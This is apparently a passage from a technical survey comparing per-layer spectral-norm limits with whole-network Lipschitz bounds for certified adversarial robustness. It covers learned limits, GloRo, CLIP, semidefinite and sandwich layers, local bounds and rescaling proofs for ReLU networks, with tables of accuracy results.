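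The penalties also differ when the product stays fixed. Three norms of 1.26 have the same product of 2, but their squares sum to only 4.76. If rescaling can even out the norms without changing the function, it lowers the sum-of-squares penalty but leaves the product penalty unchanged. Yoshida and Miyato's method thus permits unequal norms but favours equal ones.

### Limits learned during training

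Another option is to learn each layer's limit during training, as Miyato and colleagues did with the norms in their GANs. Liu and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the learned limits down.

Their networks represent shapes. A short list of numbers, the latent code, selects the shape, and a small change in the code should change the shape only gradually. The right Lipschitz constant varies from task to task: when they set the same constant by hand for two tasks of blending one shape into another, the network could fit the first but not the second. They therefore give layer i a trainable number cᵢ and minimise

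loss + α · s(c₁) · s(c₂) · … · s(cₙ), where s(c) = log(1 + eᶜ).

The function s keeps every limit positive, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues measure each layer by its largest sum of absolute weights in a row instead of its spectral norm to save computation, although the method works with either. If a row's sum exceeds the limit, the method scales the row down to meet it and leaves the other rows unchanged. With a limit of 2, the row (3, −1) becomes (1.5, −0.5), while (1, 0.5) does not change.

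They also tried the arrangement that defenders of a shared cap recommend, which limits every layer to 1 and applies a single learned factor k at the output. Adding αk to the loss penalises the bound for the whole network, as their own method does. They struggled to find a good solution this way even on a simple two-dimensional blending task, while their own method converged to a smoother result. This is some of the most direct evidence that where a network regains its scale affects training, but it is weak because they show the result as a picture without numbers and the task is very different from image classification.

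Penalising the logarithm of the product conveniently turns the product into a sum, but it caused a different problem. The penalty's gradient with respect to a limit of size s is α/s, which grows as the limit shrinks. With α at 1, the gradient is 2 at a limit of 0.5 and 100 at a limit of 0.01. Under the product penalty, the gradient for a layer's limit equals the product of the other limits, so it does not grow as that layer's limit shrinks. In one network trained with the logarithmic penalty, a layer's limit was still falling after a week.

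The learned limits made networks less sensitive than ordinary training did. In an autoencoder for handwritten digits trained the ordinary way, an attack on the latent code changed the output by 0.06 on average and 0.34 at most. With learned limits, the average change was 0.03 and the largest was 0.16. Liu and colleagues did not run the attack on a network with a shared limit.

For classifiers, *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) directly penalised the product of the layers' weight norms, ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖, in a two-layer network with 500 hidden units trained on handwritten digits. It certified predictions by their margins. Extending the method to deeper networks barely improved certification, even though training could distribute the amplification across more layers.

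Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, learn limits only for batch normalisation. They fix the spectral norm of every convolutional and fully connected layer at 1. When they also fixed the batch-normalisation layers at 1, the networks tended to diverge or failed to train at all, which is strong evidence that these layers have to supply some gain. They therefore give batch-normalisation layer j its own limit γⱼ, where Gouk and colleagues use a common one, and add

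λ_γ · (log γ₁ + log γ₂ + …)

to the loss. This is the logarithm of the product of the limits. Since their construction keeps every γⱼ at 1 or above, no term can fall below zero, and the runaway shrinkage that Liu and colleagues saw cannot occur.

The method also penalizes sharp curvature in the activation functions, so the results reflect both changes. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 trained this way reached 77.3% clean accuracy, compared with 77.4% for an ordinary one. Under projected gradient descent, a standard multi-step attack, with a Euclidean perturbation size of 0.1, its accuracy was 39.7%, compared with 37.6% for the ordinary network and 64.7% after adversarial training. The average gradient of the loss with respect to the image was slightly larger than in the ordinary network (22.0 compared with 19.7), so the learned limits did not make the loss less sensitive around typical images. Srinivas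 and colleagues did not include a version with a common γ in this comparison, so the effect of separate limits is unknown.

### Penalties that follow measured slopes

A layer's norm describes its weights alone, but the activation function decides how much of that stretch reaches the next layer. While a ReLU unit's input is negative, small changes to that input have no effect, however large the unit's weights are. Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, builds a penalty around this fact:

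(1/L) · Σ_ℓ Σᵢ φ′(zᵢ)² · ‖Wᵢ‖².

L is the number of layers, the outer sum runs over the layers, and the inner sum runs over the units in each layer. Wᵢ is the row of weights that feeds unit i, zᵢ is the unit's input, and φ′(zᵢ) is the slope of the activation function at that input. Suppose a ReLU layer has two units with rows of length 3 and 1. If both units are active, the layer contributes 9 + 1 = 10. If only the second is active, it contributes 1. Training averages this over the examples in a batch, so it most strongly penalizes layers whose units are often active and have large weights.

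Martnishn criticises spectral normalisation for applying the same constraint to every layer, regardless of where the instability starts. The criticism is fair as far as activations are concerned, but DREG adds up the squared stretch in all directions, while an attacker needs only the direction that is stretched most. With all units active, a layer with 100 singular values of 1 contributes 100 to the penalty, and a layer with a single nonzero singular value of 5 contributes only 25, although it can magnify a perturbation five times as much. The penalty also depends on the training inputs and sets no upper limit on any norm, so it gives no robustness certificate by itself.

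The evidence comes from 960 training runs covering every combination of six regularisers, four activation functions, eight datasets and five random seeds. The networks were small, with two or three hidden layers, and the penalty strength stayed the same throughout. Average test accuracy was 76.70% with DREG, 76.43% with spectral normalisation and 76.27% with no regulariser. DREG's lead was statistically significant over no regulariser but not over spectral normalisation (p = 0.18), although DREG won 20 of the 32 pairings of activation and dataset.

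On the noisy or messy datasets, spectral normalisation was slightly ahead, at 75.30% to 75.19%. The added noise consisted of wrong training labels and random disturbance of heart signals. Martnishn ran no adversarial attacks and cautions against extending the results to them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that a uniform constraint reduces accuracy and no evidence that it reduces robustness.

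### The costs of separate limits

Grouping the layers makes fixed limits easier to tune, but testing every combination of three values each for the first, middle and last layers still takes 27 training runs. Setting limits by layer shape avoids most of this tuning because only a multiplier has to be chosen, but even that can be hard. Newhouse and colleagues, who also trained transformers under a single RMS-to-RMS limit, found no principled way to choose the weight norms and tried many values instead.

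Learning the limits means choosing a penalty weight instead of the budgets. *Thermodynamically consistent machine learning model for excess Gibbs energy* (2025) uses the method of Liu and colleagues in a network that predicts how liquid mixtures depart from ideal behaviour. A higher penalty weight leads to lower learned limits, and finding the right weight still required a grid search. With a weight of zero, the model needed an ordinary penalty on the parameters to stop them from exploding.

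That explosion is the more serious risk for a classifier, because learned limits, unlike a cap of 1, allow training to lower the cross-entropy loss by scaling up the scores, and only the penalty restrains this growth. The designer also doesn't know the final bound until training ends.

Learned limits add only modest computation by comparison. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, they slowed training from about 266 passes over the data per second to 230. They add no computation at test time, because the designer can store the already shrunken weights.

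### Equal and unequal limits at the same product

An experiment would have to keep the product of the limits fixed to isolate the effect of dividing it differently among the layers. For example, it could train the same network under limits of (2, 2, 2) and (1, 2, 4) and compare the accuracies. No published experiment appears to have done this for clean, attacked or certified accuracy. The comparisons above, including the one in *LipSSD*, change both the product and its division.

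The closest result concerns image generation, and it favours equal norms. *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs* (2020) analyses what happens when the layers of a discriminator are multiplied by positive factors whose product is 1. For discriminators that satisfy a certain relation between the layers' gradients and their spectral norms, it proves that the gradient with respect to the weights is smallest when all the norms are equal. Large gradients with respect to the weights can destabilise training.

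Suppose the size of each layer's gradient is proportional to the product of the other layers' norms. With norms of 4, 1 and 0.5, the three gradients have sizes 0.5, 2 and 4, and their combined length is 4.5. If all three norms are 1.26, which gives the same product of 2, each gradient has size 1.59 and the combined length is 2.75. A layer with a small norm gets a large gradient because the other layers magnify its effect.

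To check that real discriminators satisfy the assumed relation, *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs* trained a network with four hidden layers on handwritten digits under randomly chosen divisions. At several points in training, it compared the ratios of the layers' gradients with the ratios of their norms, averaging over 64 real images. These gradients were taken with respect to the weights, but robustness depends on how the output changes with the input. For ReLU networks that differ only by rescaling, that change is the same under every division.

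## The case for limiting the whole network and leaving layers free

The margin certificate depends on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, regardless of how it is divided among the layers. Restricting that division therefore removes options without improving the guarantee. With a limit on the whole network, how much each layer stretches its input can be determined during training. This argument does not depend on the stronger claim, made by some researchers, that layer norms have no bearing on robustness.

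Limits on single layers can also rule out functions whose Lipschitz constant is low enough. The absolute value |x| never changes faster than x does, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), the second adds the two ReLU outputs, and each layer has a spectral norm of √2. Both layers exceed a shared cap of 1, and Anil and colleagues showed that no other ReLU network under that cap can compute |x| either. In *CLIP*, Bungert, Raab and colleagues (2021) use the same function to argue against bounding layers one at a time.

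Limiting the product bound to 1 also rules out this network, since √2 × √2 is 2. Removing the per-layer limits therefore solves only part of the problem as long as the product bound is still used to limit the whole network.

### Why the product bound is loose

The product bound is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, the matrix diag(2, 0.5) doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. If the next layer is diag(0.5, 2), it does the reverse, so the pair leaves every input unchanged. The true norm of the pair is 1, but the product bound is 2 × 2 = 4. With ten such pairs in a row, the true norm is still 1, but the product bound is over a million.

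Layer limits would damage this pair for no benefit. Projection with a cap of 1 halves both matrices, so together they shrink every input to a quarter of its length. Spectral clipping shrinks every input to half its length.

*Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces the looseness of the product bound to three causes. The first is dead neurons, units that never respond. If y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y), then z is always zero, because y is never negative. The product bound is a million even though the true Lipschitz constant is 0.

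Biases are the second cause. The product bound does not depend on them, so it must hold for the worst possible biases. The function sin(x) + sin(x + π) is zero everywhere, yet its two layers each have a norm of √2, which gives a product bound of 2. With both biases at zero, the function becomes 2 sin(x), and the bound of 2 is exact.

The third cause is ill-conditioned weights, meaning matrices whose largest singular value is far above their smallest nonzero one. In a ReLU network, multiplying one unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the function unchanged. But it can greatly raise the product bound, because the first matrix's norm becomes very large while the other units' weights keep the second's from shrinking to match. Rescaling the whole layer by the same factor would not affect the bound. Rescaling one unit between two identity matrices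 this way gives the diagonal pair above.

Ill-conditioning is the cause that training can undo most easily, because other weights can give the same function with a low bound. Kuang and colleagues proved this for a chain of square matrices with no activations between them, where the product of the matrices must be the identity. Minimising the product of the norms brings the bound to exactly 1, and each matrix is then a multiple of an orthogonal matrix.

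Their remedy for real networks is to minimise

loss + λ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖.

They also replace ReLU with activations such as the pair (cos, sin). The squares of the two slopes add to 1, so a unit cannot go dead. The weights can absorb any bias, because cos(x + b) equals cos(b)·cos(x) − sin(b)·sin(x).

For a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, trained on handwritten digits, the penalty lowered the average product bound from 187 to 5.69. A search for the steepest slope found a slope of 59 without the penalty and 5.18 with it, so the penalised network's bound was at most about 10% too high. Test error fell from 1.70% to 1.41%. At ε = 0.5, measured on normalised images, the error under a projected-gradient attack fell from 13.0% to 4.9%, and certified accuracy rose from zero to 68.4%.

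The new activations contributed less than the penalty. With ReLU and the same penalty, the bound was 6.37 and the steepest slope found was 5.88. This gap was equally small, but the error under attack was higher, at 8.0%. Dead neurons and biases therefore seem to have caused little looseness once training penalised the bound. However, these networks had only three weight layers, and the product bound is loosest in deep networks.

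### Training on the product bound

Lipschitz-margin training, introduced by Tsuzuku and colleagues in 2018, was an early method for including the product bound in the loss. It adds an amount based on the bound to every wrong class's score. Estimating the bound at each step takes about as much computation as adding one more image to the training batch. The margin certificate provides the guarantee if the designer recomputes the bound accurately after training.

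Tsuzuku and colleagues also measured where an ordinary network loses certified radius. The bound obtained by multiplying the layer norms was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere. Replacing the network's overall constant with one measured near each image would have gained only a further factor of 1.13. Most of the slack therefore came from multiplying the layer norms rather than from using one constant for all inputs.

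Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, changed the loss. Their GloRo networks have one extra class, which means "cannot certify". If the network predicts class j, the extra class gets the score

max over i ≠ j of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·ε,

where yᵢ is the score of class i and Kᵢ bounds how fast that score can change. Suppose the two highest scores are 3 and 2 and every K is 3. With ε at 0.141, the extra class scores 2 + 6 × 0.141, or about 2.85, so the prediction stands and no perturbation up to ε can change it. If every K were 4, the extra class would score 3.13 and win.

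Since "cannot certify" is never the right label, ordinary training lowers its score by widening the margin or lowering the bounds. Lipschitz-margin training raises the scores of all the wrong classes, while GloRo uses only the closest rival of the predicted class. Leino and colleagues argue that using only this rival avoids penalising the network for class boundaries far from the input.

GloRo training took a few seconds per pass over the data and used at most 50% more memory than ordinary training. The bound is fixed once training ends, so certification adds almost no computation to a prediction. In 2021, certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took under half a second. Randomised smoothing, which classifies thousands of noisy copies of each image and gives only a probabilistic guarantee, took over ten hours.

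Most networks are much steeper in some places than in others, which can make one constant for the whole input space a handicap. Leino and colleagues proved that, for any finite set of points, some function avoids this handicap. If a local bound certifies two points of different classes at radius ε, they must lie more than 2ε apart. A function whose score grows at a steady rate with distance from the class boundary can then certify every point with one constant, because its slope is the same everywhere. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a function or that the product bound will be accurate for it.

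In practice, the product bound's accuracy varied with the dataset. The steepest slope found was 83% of the bound on handwritten digits, about 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. If the CIFAR-10 network's true constant were as low as the slope found, calculating it exactly would raise certified accuracy from 58% to 64%. A better global bound could therefore add at most six percentage points to that network without retraining, although training under a better bound might gain more.

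Kuang and colleagues compared their penalty on the product with Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on the separate layers. The bound was 11.2 with the layer penalty and 5.7 with the product penalty. Test accuracy was nearly the same (98.5% and 98.6%), but certified accuracy at ε = 0.5 was 13% with the layer penalty and 68% to 69% with the product penalty. However, they tested only one strength of each penalty, and the network trained with the layer penalty fitted the training data more closely, which suggests that its penalty was set weaker. Kuang and colleagues attributed the difference in slack and accuracy under attack to tuning.

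### Penalising the network's own slope

Bungert and colleagues avoid the product bound altogether. Their method, CLIP, keeps a set of input pairs and adds to the loss

λ · max over the pairs (x, x′) of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖.

Before each weight update, the algorithm moves both members of every pair in the direction that increases this ratio, so that the set continues to track the steepest parts of the network. It raises λ when training accuracy is above a chosen target and lowers λ when accuracy is below it. The extra computation is modest because it can reuse gradients that training already computes.

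For the network that computes |x|, CLIP would penalise a slope of 1, whereas the product bound is 2. However, CLIP does not guarantee a bound, because the steepest slope on a finite set of pairs can be lower than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Certifying a network trained with CLIP therefore needs another method.

The experiments gave mixed results. On handwritten digits, at a training-accuracy target of 90%, accuracy under attack at ε = 2 was 36.2% with CLIP and 24.8% with a penalty on the squared weights. At a target of 95%, CLIP was slightly less accurate under attack than the penalty, with 24.4% compared with 25.4%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, CLIP was more accurate under attack at all three targets. At the 90% target, its accuracy was 13.0%, compared with 6.0% for the penalty.

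Bungert and colleagues treat the squared-weight penalty as a form of layer-wise limit, since small weights imply small norms. But the penalty shrinks every singular value without capping any, so the results do not show how CLIP compares with a direct limit on spectral norms. The digit networks also reached only about 90% clean accuracy, while Kuang and colleagues' small networks exceeded 98%.

### Semidefinite bounds

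A more accurate bound on the whole network can still come with a proof. The product bound treats an activation layer as something that never lengthens a difference. Semidefinite bounds use a more detailed fact about each unit, which is that the slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. If a unit's input changes by Δv and its output by Δz, then Δz has the same sign as Δv and is no larger, so

Δz · (Δv − Δz) ≥ 0.

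The method gives each unit's inequality a positive weight and looks for weights that together prove a limit on the change in the output. For the absolute-value network, let the input change by Δx and the outputs of the two ReLU units by p and q. The units' inputs change by Δx and −Δx. A weight of 2 on both inequalities is enough, because

Δx² − (p + q)² = (Δx − p + q)² + 2p(Δx − p) + 2q(−Δx − q).

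The first term on the right is a square, and the other two are nonnegative by the units' inequalities. The output's change, p + q, is therefore never larger than the input's. This proves that the network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, while the product bound is 2.

In larger networks, the weights come from solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that requires a certain matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, describe the resulting bounds as the most accurate computable in polynomial time. Solving the program for a trained network is practical up to roughly 10,000 units. Earlier methods that enforced the matrix condition throughout training became very slow at about 1,000 units, far too few for most image classifiers. The bounds also don't account for biases, which can still make them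 loose, as Kuang and colleagues point out.

### Sandwich layers

Wang and Manchester removed the solver from training. Their sandwich layer places the activation σ between two matrices:

h → √2 · AᵀΨ · σ(√2 · Ψ⁻¹B·h + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

Ψ is a diagonal matrix of freely trainable positive numbers, and a version of the Cayley transform turns unconstrained parameters into A and B. With a single unit, A and B are numbers, α and β, with α² + β² = 1. Ψ cancels, so the layer's steepest slope is 2αβ, which is at most α² + β² = 1. A large weight on one side of the activation therefore forces a smaller one on the other.

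Each sandwich layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. In the ordinary network, though, the weight matrix between two activations combines the output side of one sandwich layer with the input side of the next, and its norm can exceed 1. Wang and Manchester proved that a network satisfies the semidefinite condition exactly when its weights can be written in this form. The proof covers activations with slopes between 0 and 1, such as ReLU. The designer can choose any Lipschitz bound for the whole network, and the weights satisfy it at every step of training.

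One experiment measured how much of the allowed slope each method used by fitting a square wave with networks of eight hidden layers and a slope limit of 1. The steepest slope found was 99.9% of the limit with sandwich layers, 77.2% with AOL layers and 74.1% with orthogonal layers. The norms of the sandwich network's ordinary weight matrices multiplied to 65.9, so the product bound would have overstated the network's sensitivity by a factor of about 66.

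Sandwich layers also did better on photographs. On CIFAR-100, with about 48 million parameters in each network, they reached 57.5% clean accuracy and 48.5% under attack at ε = 36/255, while orthogonal layers reached 52.2% and 42.5%. The sandwich network took 78 seconds per pass over the training data, and the orthogonal network took 55. However, Wang and Manchester used ReLU by default, and orthogonal layers are usually paired with activations such as MaxMin that do not discard part of the signal. Some of the gap may therefore come from the activation.

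They compared the certified accuracy of sandwich layers with that of SLL, which limits each residual block's Lipschitz constant to 1. The table gives the results at ε = 36/255.

| Dataset | Layer type | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Sandwich | 26 million | 46.3% | 35.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL, small | 41 million | 44.9% | 34.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL, extra large | 236 million | 46.5% | 36.5% |
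| Tiny-ImageNet | Sandwich | 39 million | 33.4% | 24.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SLL, small | 167 million | 26.6% | 19.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SLL, extra large | 1.1 billion | 32.1% | 23.0% |

Sandwich layers needed far fewer parameters for a similar or better result, but on CIFAR-100 the largest SLL network still certified slightly more images.

A 2026 experiment by Kuang and colleagues favored limiting each layer. They trained two networks to classify digits, each with a Lipschitz limit of 0.1. One used sandwich layers with ReLU, and the other held each weight matrix to a norm of at most 1, rescaled the result, and used the absolute value as its activation. The layer-capped network had higher test accuracy, 98.5% to 97.8%, and about the same error under attack at ε = 0.5. Kuang and colleagues conclude that the sandwich layers' semidefinite constraint is more restrictive when all else is equal,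 but the activations also differed, and the absolute value keeps a slope of 1 or −1 where ReLU often has a slope of 0. The result suggests that a good activation can make up for a cruder bound.

### Bounds that hold near one input

Certifying an image requires a limit only on how much the network's output can change within distance ε of that image. A 2021 paper by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, used such local limits in training. The algorithm first bounds each unit's input over all perturbations up to ε. If a ReLU unit's input never rises above zero, its output stays at zero and passes on no change. The algorithm then removes that unit's row from the matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it, and multiplies the norms of the reduced matrices.

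Suppose a ReLU sits between the weight matrices diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2), whose spectral norms multiply to 4. If the first unit stays off for every perturbation up to ε, the local bound leaves out its row in the first matrix and its column in the second. The remaining norms are 0.5 and 2, so the bound falls to 1. If neither unit is guaranteed to stay off, the bound remains 4. The local bound cannot exceed the product bound, because removing a row or column cannot raise a spectral norm.

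Huang and colleagues also changed the networks so that more units would stay constant. They gave each ReLU a learned ceiling, above which its output stops rising, and penalized units whose output could still vary. This let them remove more than 45% of rows and columns. Training with the local bound improved certified accuracy more than applying it afterwards. On CIFAR-10, applying it to a network trained with an earlier method raised certified accuracy from 51.3% to 51.8%, while training with it gave 54.3%.

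The guarantee holds only for the chosen ε around the chosen image, so each image needs its own calculation. In one layer of a CIFAR-10 network, power iteration needed 137 rounds per image on average. Huang and colleagues reduced the total computation by skipping images that the ordinary product bound had certified and images that an attack had broken, which left 13.8% of the test set to process.

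The reduced matrices differ from image to image, which also complicates training. With two rounds of power iteration from a random start, clean accuracy was 76.7% but certified accuracy was only 0.5%, because the estimated norms used in training were far too low. Two rounds were enough when they started from vectors saved for each image, but saving these vectors takes extra storage.

In October 2025, Xu and Sivaranjani published a semidefinite method that reduces the computation needed for local bounds on trained networks by building up the estimates from smaller parts of the network. Kuang and colleagues compared its results on a digit classifier with the global bound for their own network, which had similar accuracy. Their bound of 5.69 was about as small as the local bounds at a radius of 1/256, and roughly a tenth of those at a radius of 0.5. At least on small networks, training for a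 simple bound can give a smaller one than a sophisticated calculation on a network that was not trained for it.

### Network targets against orthogonal layers

Huang and colleagues provide the closest comparison between a target on the product bound and a shared layer limit. The table gives their 2021 figures for CIFAR-10 at ε = 36/255, all for networks with six convolutional and two fully connected layers.

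| Training method | Activation | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | ReLU | 87.5% | 32.5% | 0.0% |
| Lipschitz-margin training | ReLU | 63.1% | 58.3% | 38.1% |
| GloRo | ReLU | 70.7% | 63.8% | 49.3% |
| Local bounds with the GloRo loss | ReLU | 76.4% | 69.2% | 51.3% |
| Orthogonal layers (Cayley) | MaxMin | 75.3% | 67.7% | 59.2% |
| GloRo | MaxMin | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
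| Local bounds | MaxMin | 77.4% | 70.4% | 60.7% |

With MaxMin, GloRo's clean accuracy was 1.7 points higher than that of orthogonal layers, and its certified accuracy was 0.8 points lower. Leaving the layers free therefore made little difference, and the loss functions may explain these small gaps. Switching GloRo from ReLU to MaxMin raised certified accuracy by 9.1 points, far more than choosing between layer limits and a network target did. The ε used in training also affects how tightly a network target constrains the network, and too strict a setting lowers clean accuracy.

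Layers without individual limits may end up resembling constrained ones. When Kuang and colleagues penalised only the product of the layers' spectral norms, the singular values within each weight matrix gathered near the largest. Orthogonal layers have this pattern from the start, but they also fix every layer's norm at 1, which the product penalty does not do.

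## When the division between layers changes what a network can compute

In a plain ReLU network, a shared spectral-norm cap, a set of layer-specific budgets and a target on the product of the norms allow exactly the same functions, provided all three set the same limit on that product. The proof relies on a property of ReLU that many components of modern networks lack.

### Rescaling a plain ReLU network

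For any positive number a, ReLU(a·z) = a·ReLU(z), so a positive factor passes straight through the activation. Take a network with n layers,

h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂), …, f(x) = Wₙhₙ₋₁ + bₙ,

and choose positive factors a₁, …, aₙ whose product is 1. Multiply each weight matrix Wᵢ by aᵢ, and each bias bᵢ by the running product Aᵢ = a₁·a₂·…·aᵢ.

The first hidden layer becomes ReLU(a₁W₁x + a₁b₁), which is a₁h₁. Suppose that layer i − 1 now outputs Aᵢ₋₁hᵢ₋₁. Layer i then computes

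aᵢWᵢ·Aᵢ₋₁hᵢ₋₁ + Aᵢbᵢ = Aᵢ(Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

and ReLU turns this into Aᵢhᵢ. The same step works for every hidden layer. At the last layer the running product is 1, so the output is still f(x).

To make the norms equal, let β be the nth root of their product and set aᵢ = β/‖Wᵢ‖. These factors multiply to 1, and every layer ends up with norm β. If the original norms multiplied to at most cⁿ, then β is at most c. Any network that meets a target of cⁿ on the product therefore has an equivalent in which every layer meets a shared cap of c. (If some layer has norm zero, the output is constant, and a network with zero weights and the right final bias gives the same output.)

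The same rescaling works for unequal budgets, with factors chosen to make the layers' norms proportional to their budgets. Limits of (2, 2, 2), (1, 2, 4) and (8, 1, 1) all allow the same functions, as does a target of 8 on the product of the norms.

*Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) proves this for a family of norms that includes the Frobenius norm. The proof uses only the fact that scaling a matrix scales its norm by the same factor, so it also works for the spectral norm. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) uses the spectral version, with the factors β/‖Wᵢ‖, as a step in a generalisation proof. Neither proof gives the layers separate biases. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) includes biases and rescales one unit at a time. *Path-conditioned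 training* (2026) states the rule for a single unit, which multiplies its incoming weights and bias by λ and divides its outgoing weights by λ.

### Clipping and rescaling the same network

Suppose three layers have norms of 4, 1 and 0.5, with a product of 2. A shared cap of about 1.26, the cube root of 2, allows the same product. The first layer's norm is far above this cap and can be reduced in two ways.

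| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original norms | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Norms after clipping | 1.26 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Rescaling factors | 0.315 | 1.26 | 2.52 | 1 |
| Norms after rescaling | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 2 |

Both resulting networks satisfy the cap. The rescaled network still computes the original function, once its first bias shrinks to 0.315 of its original size and its second to 0.397. The product of the clipped network's spectral norms is less than a third of what the cap allows.

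The harm depends on how the limit is enforced. Projection multiplies the whole first matrix by 0.315. In a network without biases, this would shrink every score and the product bound by the same factor, so predictions and certified radii would not change. In a network with biases, each bias becomes about three times too large relative to the signal it is added to, which can change predictions. Spectral clipping lowers only the largest singular values, so it usually changes the function even without biases.

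This loss comes from enforcing the cap one layer at a time, not from the cap itself, since a network exists that meets the cap and computes the original function. Later training steps can undo the loss by raising the other two norms, which are still below the cap. A designer could also avoid it by balancing the norms before each projection, so that projection would change the weights only if the product of the norms exceeded cⁿ.

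The proof also settles part of the argument over restoring scale at the output. In a plain ReLU network, a designer can move a scaling factor from a middle layer to the output layer without changing what the network computes, as long as the designer also rescales the biases to match.

### Limits on weights and limits on functions

Rescaling whole layers by factors that cancel never changes the product of their norms, but rescaling single units can. For example, diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2) have a norm product of 4, and rescaling their units turns both into identity matrices, whose product is 1. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) proves that every ReLU network has an equivalent with an arbitrarily large product bound. It also reports a search for the best unit factors on a three-layer digit classifier with 100 units per layer. The search took 31 seconds and lowered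 the product bound from 26.78 to 21.94. ECLipsE, a method based on semidefinite bounds, reached 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. The original network would fail a target of 22 on the product and the rescaled one would meet it, although the two give the same output for every image.

A limit on weight norms therefore restricts a particular set of weights rather than the function they compute. Neyshabur and colleagues get a property of the function itself by taking the smallest value of the norm measure over all weights that compute it. Even this smallest value can be well above the Lipschitz constant. In a ReLU network with one input, one output and one hidden layer, the slope changes only where a unit switches on or off, and each unit changes it by the product of its incoming and outgoing weights, ignoring signs. These changes add up to at most the product of the two layers' norms. The slope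 of |x| goes from −1 to 1, a change of 2, so any such network that computes |x| has a product of norms of at least 2, even though the Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1.

Anil and colleagues showed that a ReLU network cannot compute |x| when each layer's spectral norm is capped at 1. The rescaling proof extends this result to every set of layer caps whose product is 1, such as one that allows a norm of 10 in one layer and holds another to 0.1.

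An experiment by Gouk and colleagues shows the same gap between weights and functions. They trained networks with two hidden layers to fit sin(x) plus a small, fast ripple, capping each layer at the same λ in one of three norms. For a function with one input and one output, all three norms measure the same Lipschitz constant. The fits still differed from norm to norm, most likely because each norm permits a different set of weight matrices. (For the spectral norm, low estimates from power iteration may also have loosened the cap.)

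With λ at 1, none of the networks fitted even the slow sine wave, although its Lipschitz constant is 1. Gouk and colleagues presumed that the cause was how the optimisation proceeded. If the hidden units were ReLUs, the cap alone may explain the failure. Between −5 and 5, the slope of the sine changes by about 6.6 in total, whereas the slope of a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a norm product of 1 can change by at most 1. A second hidden layer allows more change, so this calculation does not rule out a good fit, but it suggests that a cap of 1 is severe.

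### Smooth activations and orthogonal layers

The rescaling proof works unchanged for leaky ReLU, the absolute value and MaxMin, because multiplying their inputs by a positive factor multiplies their outputs by the same factor. It fails for smooth activations such as tanh. For example, two layers with norms of (1, 1), (4, 0.25) and (0.25, 4) can compute tanh(x), 0.25·tanh(4x) and 4·tanh(x/4), respectively. All three have a norm product of 1 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, but their values at x = 10 are 1.00, 0.25 and 3.95, because the division of the norms determines how soon the unit saturates.

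Adding hidden units does not remove the difference. If both layers' spectral norms are capped at 1, a tanh network with one input, one output and one hidden layer has a second derivative of at most 0.77 at any width. The second derivative of 0.25·tanh(4x) reaches 3.08, so a network needs a larger norm in the first layer to compute this function.

GELU behaves similarly. A large norm before the activation and a small one after it make the unit resemble a ReLU, while the opposite division makes it nearly linear. Newhouse and colleagues divide GELU by its steepest slope, 1.1289, so that it does not increase the product bound, but the unit's shape still depends on the scale of its input.

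Making the activation's scale trainable can restore the lost freedom. The matrix Ψ in Wang and Manchester's sandwich layers does this by replacing σ(v + b) in each unit with ψ·σ(v/ψ + b), where ψ is a positive number. The steepest slope does not depend on ψ. With tanh and ψ = 0.25, two layers of norm 1 can compute 0.25·tanh(4x). With ReLU, ψ only rescales the bias, so it adds no new functions.

Requiring orthogonal layers breaks the equivalence for a different reason. Orthogonality constrains the ratios between a layer's singular values as well as their size, and rescaling can't change those ratios. It can turn singular values of 3 and 1 into 1 and 0.33, but never into 1 and 1. If every layer is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, the division between layers still makes no difference. In a plain chain with ReLU or MaxMin, for example, three orthogonal layers multiplied by 8, 1 and 1 give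 the same functions as three multiplied by 2, 2 and 2.

### Residual blocks

A residual block computes x + F(x), where the branch F usually contains two weight layers. If their norms are k₁ and k₂, the block's Lipschitz constant is at most

1 + k₁·k₂.

The rescaling proof still applies within the branch, so norms of (4, 0.25) and (1, 1) allow the same functions and give the same bound of 2. Rescaling can also shift norm between the layer before the first block and the layer after the last one, because doubling both a ReLU block's input and the biases in its branch doubles the block's output.

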